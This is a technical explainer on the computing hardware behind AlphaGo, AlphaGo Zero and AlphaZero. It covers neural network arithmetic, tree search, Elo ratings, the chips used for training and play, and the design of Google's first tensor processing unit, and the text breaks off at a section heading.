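# The hardware behind AlphaGo and frontier AI: specialised chips, consumer machines and copying over networks

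## What AlphaGo computes, and how hardware is measured

AlphaGo is a program that plays Go, an East Asian board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, developed it. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. According to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, the win came a decade earlier than many people had predicted. A DeepMind engineer in Seoul placed AlphaGo's stones, but Google's servers in the United States computed the moves. The servers contained tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for this kind of program. Jouppi (2016) wrote in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* that TPUs let AlphaGo look farther ahead between moves.

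The companies that build today's most capable AI systems use many thousands of comparable chips at once. People often infer that such systems cannot run on consumer machines, or that copying them across a network would be pointless. For AlphaGo, the questions are whether it could have run on a home computer and whether it could have copied itself to one.

AlphaGo could not have copied itself anywhere, because its only output was a move on the board. People could have copied its files, but whether the copy played well would have depended on how much the receiving machine could compute in the time allowed for a move.

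### Networks, weights and training

Most of AlphaGo's computing goes into neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, takes many inputs and gives a single output. In the Perceptron, an early example from Cornell in 1957, that output was either on or off (London Review of Books, 2016). A modern unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

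A layer is a set of units that all take the same inputs. Software holds the layer's weights as a table with one row per unit and one column per input, and computing all the weighted sums amounts to multiplying a matrix (the table) by a vector (the list of inputs):

y = max(0, Wx)

Here x is the list of inputs, W the table, or matrix, of weights and y the list of outputs, which become the inputs of the next layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights and needs a million multiplications and about as many additions. If the software processes many input lists together, they form a second matrix, and the layer multiplies one matrix by the other. Almost all the work is therefore multiplying and adding, in an order that the chip designer knows in advance.

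AlphaGo's networks take in the board as a 19 by 19 image. Each set of weights, called a filter, covers a small patch, and the program applies the same filter at every point of the board, so the network has few weights compared with the arithmetic it requires. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, tested versions with 128 to 384 filters per layer. With 192 filters and patches of three by three points, one layer has 3 × 3 × 192 × 192 weights, about 332,000, but applying them at all 361 points takes about 120 million multiplications. Twelve such layers have about 4 million weights and take about 1.4 billion multiplications for a single board position. At four bytes per weight, the file would be about 16 megabytes, the size of a few photographs.

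Training is the computation that finds the weights. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for millions of examples. Inference means running the trained network to produce outputs, with the weights fixed.

For the 2016 program, Silver and colleagues trained two main networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability. They trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human expert's move 57 per cent of the time. They then trained a second version further by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The value network estimates who will win from a position. They trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game the program played against itself.

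AlphaZero, a successor that DeepMind also applied to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), does without human games. Its single network outputs both a list of move probabilities **p** and a value v, the expected result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random weights, let it play itself, and adjusted the weights to reduce this quantity:

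(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted value and the actual result z. The second term shrinks as the network's probabilities get closer to **π**, the proportions in which the search described below tried the moves. The third keeps the weights, written θ, from growing large. Training for Go took 21 million games and 700,000 adjustments to the weights, each based on 4,096 positions. Playing against the trained network requires only inference.

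### How the program chooses a move

Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, describes the classic game program as a search function, which simulates the looking ahead that players do in their heads, plus an evaluation function, which gives a position a numerical score. In Go, looking ahead at everything is hopeless. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. AlphaGo and AlphaZero instead use their networks to decide which few thousand positions deserve a look. The program stores these as a tree that branches from the current position, and it grows the tree by repeating a short cycle, called a simulation:

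1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree. At each step it takes the move with the best combination of high average value so far, high probability according to the network, and few previous visits. It stops on reaching a position that it has not yet evaluated, a leaf.
2. The network runs once on the leaf and outputs a value and a set of move probabilities. Nearly all the heavy arithmetic happens here.
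3. The program sends the value back up the path, updating the average of every move along it (with the sign reversed at alternate steps, since a good position for one player is bad for the other) and adding one to each visit count.
4. When the time or the allotted number of simulations runs out, the program plays the move that it has visited most often from the current position.

The rule in the first step has an exact form. Silver and colleagues, in the 2016 paper, chose the move a with the largest value of

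Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found so far, P(a) the network's probability for the move, n(a) the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose that c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.55, so its score is 0.55 + 0.06 = 0.61. Move B has a probability of only 0.2 and a slightly lower average, 0.52, but it has had just 9 visits, and its score is 0.52 + 0.20 = 0.72. The next simulation goes to B. If B turns out badly its average falls and the visits flow back to A, which is why the final visit counts are a good guide to the best move.

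At each leaf, the 2016 program also played the game out to the end with a crude, fast policy and averaged the result with the value network's estimate. The crude policy took 2 microseconds to pick a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. AlphaZero evaluates leaves with its network alone.

### Strength, time and the Elo scale

How well the program plays depends on its weights and on how many evaluations the hardware completes in the time allowed. With good weights, the program can play well even without search. Silver and colleagues had their self-play policy network choose each move from a single evaluation, and it won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. More hardware also helps. AlphaGo running on many machines won 77 per cent of its games against AlphaGo on one machine. A larger network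 predicts moves more accurately but takes longer to evaluate, so the search covers fewer positions in the same time.

Under the match rules, which Google DeepMind (2016) announced beforehand, each player had two hours, then three extra periods of 60 seconds. The fifth game ran to 280 moves, 140 for each side, so the two hours come to about 51 seconds a move. At 3 milliseconds per evaluation, a machine that handled one position at a time would evaluate about 17,000 positions in that time. AlphaZero's hardware was much faster, completing 800 simulations in 200 milliseconds in its training games, or 4,000 a second. A machine a hundred times slower would complete 40 a second. It could still play with the same weights and the same rules for choosing moves, but it would either play worse or need a hundred times as long for the same search. A home computer with enough memory can therefore run a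 program of this kind, but how strongly it plays depends on the computer's speed.

Programmers measure playing strength on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. The ratings R of two players give the probability that A beats B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Only the difference between two players' ratings affects the expected score. Equal ratings mean 50 per cent. A lead of 200 points means 76 per cent, the figure that Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* gives for the best chess program against the best human. A lead of 400 points means 91 per cent. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with 79 per cent and with roughly one amateur rank in Go. By the same formula, the 77 per cent score of the many-machine AlphaGo corresponds to a lead of about 210 points. The AlphaZero paper prints the formula with e, about 2.718,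 in place of 10, but that would make 230 points worth only 64 per cent, so the ratings almost certainly use 10. Ratings also depend on the pool of players and the time limits, so a number from one tournament may not mean the same in another.

### Chips and their units

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip in every computer. It has relatively few cores, each of which can run long, varied sequences of instructions quickly. In the 2016 version of AlphaGo, the CPUs ran the tree search, which involves constant comparing and branching.

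A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of relatively simple arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers devised this arrangement for drawing images, but it suits matrix multiplication just as well. The 2016 version of AlphaGo used GPUs to evaluate its networks, and companies still typically used GPUs for training a year later, according to Fortune (2017).

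An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has only the circuitry needed for one kind of job, which makes it fast and efficient at that job but poor or useless at others. CIO's *Google's Tensor Processing Unit said to advance Moore's Law seven years* describes ASICs as chips that "do one thing really well". The TPU is an ASIC for neural networks. The word "accelerator" covers both TPUs and data-centre GPUs.

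The main speed figure for any of these chips is operations per second, counting each multiplication or addition as one operation. A teraflop is a trillion such operations per second on numbers with a fractional part. The example network above needs about 2.9 billion multiplications and additions per position, so a chip that sustained one teraflop would take about 3 milliseconds. Chips usually run well below their rated speed.

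A rated speed also means little unless you know how many bits each number has. Eight bits make a byte. A 32-bit number takes four bytes and is precise to about seven decimal digits, while an 8-bit number takes one byte and can have only 256 different values. Shorter numbers need less memory and fewer transistors to multiply, so a chip can be designed to do more operations per second. TOP500's *Google Reveals Major Upgrade and Expanded Role for TPU* lists 180 teraflops for Google's second TPU and up to 120 for Nvidia's V100 GPU. The V100's figure is for a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, so the two speeds are comparable only if Google's figure is too.

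Memory capacity, in bytes, determines which networks a machine can hold. The example network's 4 million weights take 16 megabytes as 32-bit numbers and 4 megabytes as 8-bit ones, and any home computer has that much to spare. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read from its memory each second. At 50 gigabytes a second, a plausible rate for a desktop computer, reading those 16 megabytes takes about a third of a millisecond. The network's speed is limited by whichever takes longer, reading the weights or doing the arithmetic. On a one-teraflop chip, this network's arithmetic takes longer, because each filter is read once and used at 361 points. A network that uses each weight only once per reading can easily be limited by memory bandwidth instead.

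Link speed is the rate at which data moves between machines. Engineers quote it in bits per second, so a figure in bytes is eight times smaller. Cheung (2016), in *GCP ユーザーに “光速” を提供する新しい FASTER 海底ケーブル*, announced an undersea cable between Japan and the United States that carries 60 terabits a second, around ten million times as much as an average cable modem. The modem therefore carries about 6 megabits, or 0.75 megabytes, a second, and would take 21 seconds to deliver the 16-megabyte file. The desktop computer reads the same data from its own memory more than 60,000 times faster. Links also have a delay, the time a signal takes to arrive, which a higher link speed does not shorten.

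## The machines that trained AlphaGo and the machines that played

DeepMind used computers first to train AlphaGo's weights and then to play with them. Popular writers often confuse the training hardware with the playing hardware, and accounts of the playing hardware conflict for two of the most famous matches. DeepMind's own papers clear up most of this confusion.

### What each version played on

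DeepMind has published the playing hardware and strength of four versions. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol five months later. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals around New Year 2017. In May it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented that October, learned entirely from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated all four at five seconds of thinking time per move:

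| Version | Playing hardware | Elo rating | Lead over previous version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs, many machines | 3,144 | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs, many machines | 3,739 | 595 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs, one machine | 4,858 | 1,119 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs, one machine | 5,185 | 327 |

AlphaGo Fan's Elo rating is 3,140 in the 2016 paper rather than 3,144, with the same 176 GPUs and 1,202 CPUs. A four-point difference changes the expected score by about half a percentage point, so the two papers agree.

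Ratings based only on games between versions of one program come out unrealistically high, so Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation. They added no human results for Master or Zero, so those ratings are based on games between programs. In slower games, with two hours for each side, Zero won 89 out of 100 against Master, close to the 87 per cent score that its 327-point rating lead predicts.

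The machine that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 used 48 TPUs, as the 2017 paper reports. Some accounts instead give it 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, or 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and others mention TPUs without saying how many. Both sets of CPU and GPU figures come from the 2016 paper, which appeared about six weeks before the match. The machine with 176 GPUs played Fan Hui, and the one with 280 was the largest in a test of how strength grows with hardware. Google did not reveal that it had TPUs until May 2016, so anyone writing about the match in March had only the GPU figures.

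Sources disagree on whether AlphaGo used one TPU or four in the Ke Jie match. Okun, reporting from Wuzhen on a talk by David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, wrote that Master ran on a single machine with one TPU. The 2017 paper lists a single machine with four. Both are probably right, because the Wuzhen machine used Google's second-generation TPU, a board carrying four chips, and Google used the name "TPU" for both the board and the chip. The 180 teraflops quoted earlier for the second TPU is the rating of a whole board. AlphaGo Zero also used four TPUs when it later played AlphaZero, but these were first-generation chips, running alongside 44 CPU cores, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final version of the AlphaZero paper.

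### More chips with the same weights

The ratings above do not isolate the effect of hardware, because the weights changed along with the chips. The 2016 paper has a cleaner test. Silver and colleagues kept the networks fixed, allowed two seconds a move and varied the processors:

| GPUs | CPUs | Search threads | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 | 40 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 40 | 2,738 |
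| 4 | 48 | 40 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 40 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 12 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 24 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 40 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 64 | 3,168 |

A search thread is one of several copies of the search procedure that explore the same tree at the same time. The first four rows are for a single machine, and the rest are for many machines working together.

The second GPU added 557 points, while the next six together added 152. A single GPU has to run both the policy network and the value network. At about 3 milliseconds per evaluation, it can do fewer than 700 in two seconds, which is probably too few for a good search.

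Going from 8 GPUs to 176 means 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs. It bought 250 points, or about 56 per doubling of the GPUs. The rating formula turns the 250 points into an expected score:

1 / (1 + 10^(−250/400)) ≈ 0.81

The larger set-up's actual score was the 77 per cent mentioned earlier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 70 to 82, so the ratings and the results are consistent. (The paper has the same 77 per cent, and the same two ratings, for a tournament at five seconds a move, so it is unclear which time limit the figure belongs to.)

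The individual steps are much less certain. The 280-GPU version won 53 per cent of its games against the 176-GPU version, close to the 54 per cent that a 28-point lead predicts, but the interval runs from 39 to 67 per cent. The 112-GPU version beat the 176-GPU version in direct games, winning 64 per cent, with an interval from 43 to 80 per cent. There were too few games to rank neighbouring set-ups, but the overall pattern of shrinking returns is clear enough, since the 280-GPU version was only 278 points ahead of the 8-GPU version.

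Part of the reason is the search itself. Looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by the number of moves worth considering, so doubling the evaluations adds only a fraction of a move. Working in parallel also wastes some effort. In the many-machine version, one master computer holds the whole tree. It sends leaf positions to GPUs, which run the networks, and to CPUs, which play the games out quickly to the end. To keep the workers busy, the master has to choose new leaves before the results for earlier ones have come back. The program temporarily counts a path under evaluation as three extra lost games, which pushes the other threads towards different moves, including some that a search working on one position at a time would have skipped.

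Parallel search is still valuable. With 8 GPUs but only one search thread, AlphaGo's rating was 2,203, barely higher than with one GPU and 40 threads, presumably because the single thread left most of the GPUs idle.

Crazy Stone, the best commercial program of the time, had a rating of 1,929 at five seconds a move. AlphaGo with no GPUs, and therefore no policy or value network, had a rating of 1,457 at the same speed. With one GPU and two seconds a move, it was about 250 points ahead of Crazy Stone. Silver and colleagues had fixed the scale by giving Fan Hui, the European champion, his published rating of 2,908, so the single machine with 8 GPUs played at about his level. That machine also had 48 CPUs, which made it more powerful than a home computer but much smaller than the system DeepMind used in the match, which had 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

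### Better weights on fewer chips

Master was 1,119 points stronger than Lee on a twelfth as many TPUs. With that gap, Lee would win about one game in 630. Achieving the same gain through hardware alone, at 56 points per doubling, would have taken about 20 doublings, or a machine a million times as large. This is only an extrapolation, and it probably understates the hardware needed because the returns shrink. Okun reported that Silver put Master's computation at a tenth of Lee's, so newer chips do not explain the gain either. Silver also said that Master could give Lee a three-stone handicap, but warned that handicaps between programs may not carry over to human players.

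The improvement came from the networks and how they learned. Silver and colleagues separately tested two changes to the network's design. The first was a residual network, which adds the input of each two-layer block to that block's output. Each block then only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. AlphaGo Lee's networks had 12 convolutional layers each, while AlphaGo Zero's had 39 in the smaller version and 79 in the larger. The second change was to merge the policy and value networks into one, as in AlphaZero.

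To measure the effects, Silver and colleagues trained four networks, covering every combination of the old and new designs, on the same two million self-play games. They then ran each one with the same search at five seconds a move. The residual design added over 600 points, and merging the networks added around 600 more. Merging saves time, because one evaluation replaces two, but they thought the main benefit was that a network with two tasks has to learn features of the board that are useful for both. The two gains add up to roughly Master's lead over Lee, but this is partly coincidence, because the test used Zero's search and games.

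The training method also changed. Fan's value network learned from games that the policy network played without search. Lee's learned from fast games played by the whole program, including search, and DeepMind repeated this process several times. Master and Zero used the method described earlier for AlphaZero, in which the network also learns to predict the search's choices. A search of 1,600 simulations usually finds better moves than the network does on its own, so after each round of training, the network can find in a single evaluation some of the moves that previously required a search. The next search uses the improved network and finds better moves again.

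Like the old program, Master used hand-designed input features, quick playouts at the leaves, and a first round of training on human games. Zero dropped all three. According to Okun's report, Master learned purely from the games of earlier versions and had two separate networks, but the later paper is more detailed.

By the arithmetic of the previous section, Zero's 79-layer network has about 46 million weights and needs about 17 billion multiplications per position, compared with about 5 billion for Lee's two networks together. With the same amount of computation, Zero could therefore evaluate less than a third as many positions, but it evaluated them so much better that it was a much stronger player.

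Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero with its search switched off, so that it ran its network once per move and played the move with the highest probability. Its rating was 3,055, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched for five seconds per move on 176 GPUs. By these ratings, the network alone would win about 37 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Fan and would be the favourite against Fan Hui. Any computer that can hold the network can play at this level, because even a slow one can run it once per move. Search on four TPUs added 2,130 points, so hardware still made the difference between the strength of a good professional and play far beyond any human.

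Electricity use fell along with the number of chips. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, compared the versions by thermal design power, the maximum heat a chip's cooling must handle. The total is over 40,000 watts for Fan's GPUs, roughly 10,000 for Lee's TPUs, and a small fraction of that for Master and Zero. They credited hardware first for the drop, and "more recently algorithmic advances".

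### The machines that did the training

DeepMind used fewer chips to train AlphaGo Fan, the first version, than to play with it. Silver and colleagues trained its networks on 50 GPUs, taking about three weeks to train the policy network on human games, one day to train it through games against earlier versions of itself, and one week to train the value network. The match machine had 176 GPUs, but training ran for much longer than a game. It took about 1,450 GPU-days, and possibly more, since this may leave out the work of generating the value network's 30 million games. A three-hour game on 176 GPUs takes 22 GPU-days, so training used about as much computing as 66 games.

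The balance shifted with AlphaGo Zero because the program had to produce all its own training material. In the shorter of two runs it played 4.9 million games in three days, and each move took a search of 1,600 simulations, lasting about 0.4 seconds. The 2017 paper gives no figure for the chips that played these games. But if a game lasts about 150 moves, the searches add up to 294 million seconds, so more than 1,100 games must have been running at once, on average. The longer run, which produced the version rated 5,185, took 40 days and 29 million games.

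Training the network was a smaller job. Silver and colleagues did it on 64 GPUs, although Zero played its matches on TPUs. Each GPU calculated weight adjustments for 32 positions at a time, or 2,048 across all the GPUs, and 19 CPU servers kept the shared copy of the weights.

AlphaZero is the only system in the family for which DeepMind has published the hardware for both halves of training. In the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the weights. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, and the Go program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours. The final paper, published in 2018, lists 16 second-generation TPUs rather than 64, and 13 days of training for Go rather than 34 hours, with the program overtaking AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours rather than 8. The 5,000 TPUs and the times for chess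 and shogi are the same in both papers.

A first-generation TPU has a rated peak of 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The self-play chips together could therefore do at most

5,000 × 92 trillion = 460,000 trillion operations a second,

or 4.6 × 10¹⁷.

Playing the games took many more chips than learning from them because it ran the network far more often. At 150 moves a game and 800 simulations a move, the 21 million games of the 2017 Go run took about 2.5 trillion evaluations, while training processed only about 2.9 billion positions (700,000 batches of 4,096). Learning from a position takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as evaluating it, because the training program runs the network forwards and then works backwards to find how each weight should change. Even so, self-play needed almost 300 times as much arithmetic as training. The ratio of chips was lower, 78 to 1, but the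 two ratios need not match because the two groups of chips were of different generations and used different number formats.

The published numbers are consistent with each TPU playing about one game at a time. At 0.2 seconds a move, 21 million games of 150 moves take 630 million seconds. Five thousand TPUs would finish them in 35 hours, close to the 34 hours the paper reports.

Self-play is also easy to spread over thousands of chips. Each game is independent, so a chip needs only a recent copy of the weights and sends back only finished games. This later let volunteers train Go programs on their own computers. The chips that do the learning, however, need fast links because they have to combine their adjustments at every step before any can continue.

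After training, AlphaZero played on a single machine with four TPUs. Training had used 5,064, about 1,270 times as many. The 34-hour run used 170,000 TPU-hours for self-play alone, so the four-TPU machine would have needed almost five years to play the same training games, and about 44 years to play those of the 13-day run. If AlphaZero used the smaller, 39-layer design, the trained network was a file of about 90 megabytes.

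DeepMind (2018) compared the inference speed of a first-generation TPU to that of Nvidia's Titan V, a high-end desktop graphics card that it called "commodity hardware", though it noted that the two designs are not directly comparable. On that estimate, a machine with four Titan Vs and a good set of CPUs could have done the work of the four-TPU machine that used the file.

AlphaZero still won its match against Stockfish, the champion chess program, when Silver and colleagues gave it a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. In shogi, it won 46 per cent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 champion, with a hundredth of the time. Having a tenth of the time is much the same as having chips a tenth as fast, so by this test less than half of one TPU would have been enough to beat Stockfish.

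## What makes a tensor processing unit specialised

A specialised chip does certain computations faster, with less energy or at lower cost than a general-purpose chip, but it does not make any new computation possible. Alan Turing stated this principle in 1950, in a passage that Lu quotes in *AI, Native Supercomputing and the Revival of Moore's Law* (2017). Turing wrote that, apart from speed, "it is unnecessary to design various new machines to do various computing processes", because one digital computer can do them all with suitable programs.

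A laptop's CPU can reproduce every multiplication that a TPU performs, to the last digit, if it has enough memory to hold the numbers, though it may take a long time. The first TPU, however, cannot run a web browser or even AlphaGo's tree search, because it has only about a dozen instructions and depends on another computer to send them.

A large enough difference in speed can be a practical barrier. A one-second job takes 40 seconds on a machine 40 times slower, and about 12 days on a machine a million times slower. The size of the difference therefore matters for AlphaGo. In *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) measured the difference in speed between the first TPU and a CPU and a GPU of the same period.

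### How the first TPU works

Google started the tensor processing unit project in 2013, after projecting that three minutes of voice search a day per user would force it to double its data centres. It wanted an inference chip with ten times the performance of GPUs for the same cost, and it bought GPUs for training. The engineers began with FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure, but dropped them because they were too slow to compete with GPUs. The custom chip went from design to deployment in 15 months.

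The TPU sits on a card that plugs into an ordinary server. To run a network, it goes through these steps:

1. The server's CPU sends the inputs, which go into a 24-megabyte buffer on the chip.
2. The TPU reads weights from 8 gigabytes of separate memory beside the chip. They arrive in square tiles of 256 by 256, one byte per weight.
3. A grid of 256 by 256 cells multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds up the products. The sums leave the bottom of the grid and collect in a store called the accumulators.
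4. Another unit applies the layer's last operation, such as replacing negative sums with zero, and puts the results back in the buffer, where they become the inputs of the next layer.
5. After the last layer, the TPU sends the outputs back to the CPU.

The grid does nearly all the arithmetic. Each cell holds one weight. In every clock cycle, it multiplies that weight by the number arriving from the left, adds the product to the number arriving from above, and passes the sum down and the input to the right. Engineers call this design a systolic array, after the heartbeat, because data moves through it in regular pulses. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) describes the timing cycle by cycle, and a two-by-two grid is enough to follow it.

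Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = 2x₁ + 1x₂
y₂ = 3x₁ + 4x₂

The left column of the grid holds the weights for y₁ (2 above 1), and the right column holds those for y₂ (3 above 4). The first input list is (5, 6) and the second is (1, 2). The x₁ values enter the top row, and the x₂ values enter the bottom row one cycle later, so that each meets the correct partial sum.

| Cycle | Top left (2) | Bottom left (1) | Top right (3) | Bottom right (4) |
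| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 × 5 = 10 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 10 + 1 × 6 = **16** | 3 × 5 = 15 | – |
| 3 | – | 2 + 1 × 2 = **4** | 3 × 1 = 3 | 15 + 4 × 6 = **39** |
| 4 | – | – | – | 3 + 4 × 2 = **11** |

The bold numbers leave the grid as results, (16, 39) for the first list and (4, 11) for the second. If a third list had followed, all four cells would have been busy in cycle 3.

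The chip reads each input from the buffer once and uses it in every column it passes through, which gives 256 multiplications per read in the full-sized grid. The cells themselves never access memory. This saves energy, because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than the arithmetic does. The design also saves space. Lu, who worked for a chip start-up, points out that the equivalent unit in a GPU is a simplified processor core, while a systolic cell is little more than a multiplier and an adder, so more of them fit on a chip. Lu sees delay as the drawback, since numbers have to pass through every cell on their way across.

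Long queues of inputs hide most of that delay. Zhang and colleagues give the time to process B input lists on an N by N grid as 2N + B cycles. With N at 256, one list takes 513 cycles and 1,000 lists take 1,512, so 1,000 times the work takes about three times as long. The TPU improves on this by starting the next block of inputs right behind the last one, and by loading the next tile of weights while the current one is in use.

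The peak speed follows from the size of the grid and the clock rate of 700 million cycles a second. Each cell does one multiplication and one addition per cycle:

65,536 cells × 2 operations × 700 million = 92 trillion operations a second.

A network reaches that speed only if its layers fit the grid. One of Google's speech and text networks used tables of 600 by 600 weights, which take nine tiles of 256 by 256 to cover. The tiles have room for about 590,000 weights but the table has only 360,000, so almost 40 per cent of the cells' work is wasted. A 512 by 512 grid would have a higher rated speed, but Jouppi and colleagues calculated that it would process the table more slowly. It would need only four tiles, but each would take four times as long, raising the total from 18 to 32 microseconds.

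### What the designers left out

Much of a CPU's hardware is there to handle programs whose course is hard to predict. Caches automatically keep recently used data close to the processor. Branch prediction guesses which instructions will come next, and out-of-order execution rearranges instructions to keep the chip busy while it waits for data. The first TPU has none of these features because the order of operations in a neural network is fixed in advance, so software can schedule every data transfer before the program starts.

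Control circuits take up 2 per cent of the TPU's area, compared with 30 per cent for arithmetic and 37 per cent for data buffers. Jouppi and colleagues say control takes up a much larger share of a CPU or GPU, but they don't give a figure. The TPU has 25 times as many multiply-add units as the GPU they tested. Its area is at most half the CPU's, and it draws 40 watts when busy, compared with the CPU's 145.

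Leaving these features out also made the chip's timing steadier. Caches and prediction speed up the average request, but Google's services had to answer 99 per cent of requests within a fixed limit, often 7 milliseconds.

Much of the rest of the saving comes from using short numbers. According to Jouppi and colleagues, multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area needed to multiply 16-bit numbers with a fractional part. For addition, the savings are 13-fold in energy and 38-fold in area.

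Eight bits are usually enough for inference because small errors in the weights rarely change the answer. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, 8-bit numbers divide that range into steps of about 0.008, and rounding moves each weight by at most 0.004. In a sum of several hundred products, some errors push the total up and others push it down, so they largely cancel. A Go network can also tolerate some error in its move probabilities, because it only has to rank the good moves above the bad ones. The sums need more digits, so the accumulators keep them at 32 bits.

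Training requires more numerical precision than inference. One adjustment might change a weight by 0.0001, and rounding to the nearest 0.008 would erase it every time the program repeated it. In the 1990s, the builders of SPERT-II, an early neural network computer, found that even 16 bits were too few for training. They had to join two 16-bit numbers, which doubled the training time. The first TPU was therefore an inference chip. Google's second TPU could handle numbers with a fractional part, which made it suitable for training too.

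The first TPU runs at full speed with 8-bit weights and inputs, at half speed if either the weights or the inputs are 16-bit, and at a quarter of full speed if both are.

### When memory is the limit

The grid can use weights far faster than the memory can supply them. Jouppi and colleagues analysed this with the roofline model, a standard way of finding which part of a computer holds a program back. Operational intensity is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it reads from memory. The highest speed it can reach is

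the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operational intensity).

On a graph of speed against intensity, this makes a line that slopes upwards and then goes flat, like the edge of a roof. On the slope, the chip is short of data, and faster arithmetic would not help. On the flat part, faster memory would not help. The two parts meet at the ridge point. For the first TPU, whose memory delivers 34 gigabytes a second, it lies at

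65,536 × 700 million / 34 billion ≈ 1,350 multiply-adds per byte of weights.

Counting multiplications and additions separately, as in the figure of 92 trillion, would double this to 2,700. The CPU and GPU in the comparison reach their ridge points much sooner:

| | Intel Haswell CPU | Nvidia K80 GPU | First TPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak speed, trillion operations/s | 1.3 | 2.8 | 92 (8-bit) |
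| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Ridge point, multiply-adds per byte | 13 | 9 | 1,350 |
| Power when busy, watts | 145 | 98 | 40 |

All figures are for one die, a single piece of silicon, and a K80 card carries two. The TPU has the slowest memory of the three, so its advantage depends on programs that use each weight many times after reading it from memory.

In a fully connected layer, where every unit takes every input, the chip uses each weight in one multiplication per input list. With one-byte weights, the operational intensity equals the batch size, the number of input lists that the chip processes together, so reaching the ridge point would take a batch of 1,350. A convolutional network such as AlphaGo's reuses its filters across the board, so it uses each weight 361 times per position. A batch of four positions gives 1,444 uses per weight, which is enough to pass the ridge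 point.

Jouppi and colleagues tested six networks that represented 95 per cent of the inference work in Google's data centres. There were two of each kind: multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of fully connected layers; LSTMs, which process sequences such as speech or text; and convolutional networks (CNNs). The ceilings in this table come from the roofline formula:

| Network | Multiply-adds per byte | Ceiling, trillion operations/s | Measured | Speed relative to CPU | Speed relative to GPU |
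| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP0 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 | 71.0 | 26.3 |

The formula predicts most of the results well. Four of the six networks fall on the slope, and three of those come within about 15 per cent of their ceiling. On LSTM1, the specialised chip was no faster than the GPU.

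However, a network with high intensity can still run far below the peak. CNN1 lies beyond the ridge point but reached less than a sixth of the peak. Some of its layers have too few filters to fill the grid, so about half the cells held no useful weights even when the grid was running. CNN1 also ends in four fully connected layers with an intensity of only 32, and the grid was stalled for about a third of the time while their weights loaded.

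The TPU's memory was slow because the schedule was short. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that using the K80's type of memory would have lowered the ridge point from 1,350 to 250 and roughly tripled the TPU's average speed, while adding about 10 watts per chip. Later TPUs have much faster memory.

### AlphaGo on the TPU, the GPU and the CPU

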